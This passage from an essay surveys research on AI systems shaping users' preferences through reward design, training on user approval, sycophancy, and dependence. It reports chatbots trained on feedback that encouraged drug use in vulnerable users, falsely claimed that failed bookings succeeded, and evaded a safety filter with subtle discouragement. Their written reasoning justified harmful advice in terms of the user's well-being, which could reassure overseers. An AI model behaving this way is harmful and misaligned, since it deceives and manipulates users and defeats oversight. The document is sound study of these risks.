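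In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob naturally values seeing them at −100. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values them at +100, and he changes back if the AI stops. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and the AI acts for five steps. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him conspiracy theories throughout is worth −100 + 4 × 100 = 300. It is worth 500 by his final preferences and −500 by his initial ones.

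The researchers compare eight possible objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each moment | rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | the person at the end | ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | can lock in bad preferences |
| Natural shifts | the person as they would have become without the AI | gives no credit for helping people improve on that |
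| Constrained real-time reward | the person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | may allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | the person now, with no regard for later steps | allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | every set of preferences the person could come to have | often allows only inaction |

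An AI rewarded for satisfying Bob's initial preferences gains nothing by making him easier to please later, so this seems the safest option. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him that way, and will change him back if he loses interest.

An AI that serves someone's initial preferences can push them away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and continues even once he is miserable. The natural-shifts objective, which is based on the preferences he would have had without the AI, leads to the same behaviour because he would have kept the ambition.

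Short-sighted training, as in MONA, prevents only some of these harms. Carroll and colleagues show that a longer planning horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives the agent more time to benefit from them. In Bob's case, influence becomes worthwhile for the agent at the third step. They also prove that, in a simple world where the agent can permanently change a person once, an agent that plans far enough ahead will do so if the change raises the average real-time reward it can get in the long run. However, an agent with a short horizon can miss the later harm from influence. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so only an agent that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

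The last objective in the table, which is the researchers' own, allows an action plan only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. It then rules out a plan if another permitted plan is better for one version and no worse for the rest. This can permit useful influence when all the versions agree, but in Bob's case they don't, so the AI does nothing.

These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. A deeper problem is that any formula using only these numbers can give the same result for cases that many people would judge differently. Suppose that, instead of showing Bob conspiracy theories, the AI persuades him to go for a daily run, which he dreads at first and comes to love. The numbers could be identical, but many people would now want the AI to influence him.

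### Training a chatbot on users' approval

The same problem arises in conversations with language models, where the person being influenced often also supplies the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, on the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, they rated the conversations, and training made the approved replies more likely.

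The researchers built four kinds of conversation, each with a flaw in the feedback:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the failure themselves.
- Some users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and gave better ratings afterwards if they had tried it.
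- Others asked political questions and approved of agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The chatbot encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views.

Most people wouldn't approve of a therapist who encouraged their addiction. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users approving of such encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. If approval is worth 1 and disapproval −1, good advice for everyone earns an average of 0.96, harmful encouragement for everyone earns −0.96, and treating the two groups differently earns 1. Training produced the targeted behaviour even though it earns only 0.04 more on this scale than good advice for everyone.

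The background descriptions of the susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions didn't reveal this. The users' approval was still simulated, and the researchers call the setup for advice about harmful choices unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so.

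Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety examples reduced the harm only slightly, even when these made up 75% of the training data. Filtering harmful conversations from the data with another model, GPT-4o-mini, worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about success. But the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking in ways that looked harmless enough to pass the filter, such as asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

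Standard tests would have missed most of this. Scores for flattery and toxic language often stayed the same after training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they did not differ from the original model's. Adding the safety examples improved the scores even though the harmful therapy advice continued. When the researchers let a model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, which might have reassured an overseer who read it.

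### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI met a version of this problem in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. That May, the company wrote that the updated model had been validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model had done well on OpenAI's usual tests, and users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage and went ahead with the release.

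If a reply encourages a user to send their brother a furious message, the user gives it a thumbs-up before the brother answers. OpenAI did not measure how many people were harmed, so the case shows how the reward failed but not how much harm it caused.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls this kind of behaviour sycophancy, which it defines as endorsing a false belief that the user's prompt reveals. Warning people about it may not be enough. Suppose an impartial chatbot would support a claim two times in three if it were true, and one time in three if it were false. A trusting user who starts at 50% will be 97% sure of the claim after five supportive replies. A wary user who also starts at 50%, but assumes that half of all replies are pure flattery, will still become 75% sure.

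*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) studies a mathematical model of a perfectly logical user who updates both their beliefs and their estimate of how much the chatbot flatters them. The user soon notices extreme flattery and becomes sceptical, but can become confident of something false when the flattery is less obvious. The model may understate the danger because real people don't reason perfectly, but it also leaves out their ability to ask a friend.

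### Trials with people

Experiments suggest that people who receive flattering advice don't object to it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

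Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, tested replies that used false authority, urgency or claims about what other people do. Among 120 participants, these replies significantly changed how much people trusted the system and how often they complied. Both studies support the idea that a chatbot can change the judgement its developer relies on, but they provide less evidence on whether the change lasts.

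In a longer trial run by OpenAI and MIT in 2025, people used ChatGPT for four weeks after random assignment to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). The researchers registered their questions in advance, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the outcomes as loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use.

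On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks, but also socialised slightly less with other people. The trial can't show that using a chatbot caused either change, because every participant used one. Holidays or the season might have had the same effect. The random assignment does allow other comparisons, such as between a neutral voice and an engaging one.

People who spent longer with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, socialise less and show more dependence. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of resulting from it.

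*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) makes this criticism of the earlier trial and includes the missing comparison. It assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect overall on users' social lives or relationships. This is somewhat reassuring about light use, but a trial of this size could easily miss serious harm to a few people. If 2% were susceptible, a group of about 90 would include only one or two such people.

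### What developers measure

OpenAI now tests its models for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot. A simulated user holds a long conversation with the model, which is better than rating single replies because dependence may become apparent only after many turns. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy, and it rose from 0.857 for GPT-5.1 to 0.981 for GPT-5.5.

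Even when a model scores high per message, many of its conversations can contain a reply that breaks the policy. If failures were independent, a conversation with 50 replies from GPT-5.5 would have a 62% chance of containing at least one such reply, and one with GPT-5.1 would almost certainly contain one. Ordinary conversations should contain fewer violations if the simulated users are harder to handle than most real users.

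The average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A score of 0.981 could come from a model that occasionally gives every user a slightly unsuitable reply, or from one that fails 1.9% of users in every message and treats the rest perfectly. The second case is close to the pattern that Williams and colleagues produced. OpenAI would have to publish results for each type of simulated user, including the most dependent, for readers to distinguish the two.

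*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates how often a model uses manipulative techniques from how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. The researchers measured both in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, and some of the decisions had real stakes. OpenAI's policy score measures the model's behaviour, not its effect on people. It doesn't record whether someone sees less of their friends six months later, and tests with simulated users can't measure that.

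Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings could also miss this, because someone who has grown dependent on a chatbot may look back on the past six months and sincerely approve.

### Penalising the clear cases

Designers may be able to penalise some kinds of influence without first settling which kinds are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count when preferences change. Similarly, courts punish fraud even though philosophers still disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation.

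Many of the worst cases are clearly harmful by any standard in the table of objectives. A traveller who learns that the chatbot lied about a flight will object, and would have objected beforehand. A program can detect that lie without any information about the traveller's mind, by checking whether the reply claimed success after the booking tool returned an error. Developers could write similar rules against false claims about a product or encouragement to take drugs, and test these rules on simulated users who are especially easy to influence.

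This is a good reason to start with clear cases, but in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, blocking them was not enough. Once the filter blocked lies about bookings, the model learned a form of discouragement that passed the filter, because it was still rewarded for users' approval. Rules against clear manipulation should therefore work better if the developer also gives immediate approval less weight in training, or stops using it for conversations where the user is likely to be vulnerable.

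An assistant can cause harm without sending any bad messages. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, warn that people who rely on AI for knowledge may lose their own skills. An assistant that accurately checks every source for a journalist breaks no rule, but after two years the journalist may be unable to tell when it makes a mistake. A developer could detect this only by testing the journalist's skill without the assistant and comparing it with that of similar people who had worked without one.
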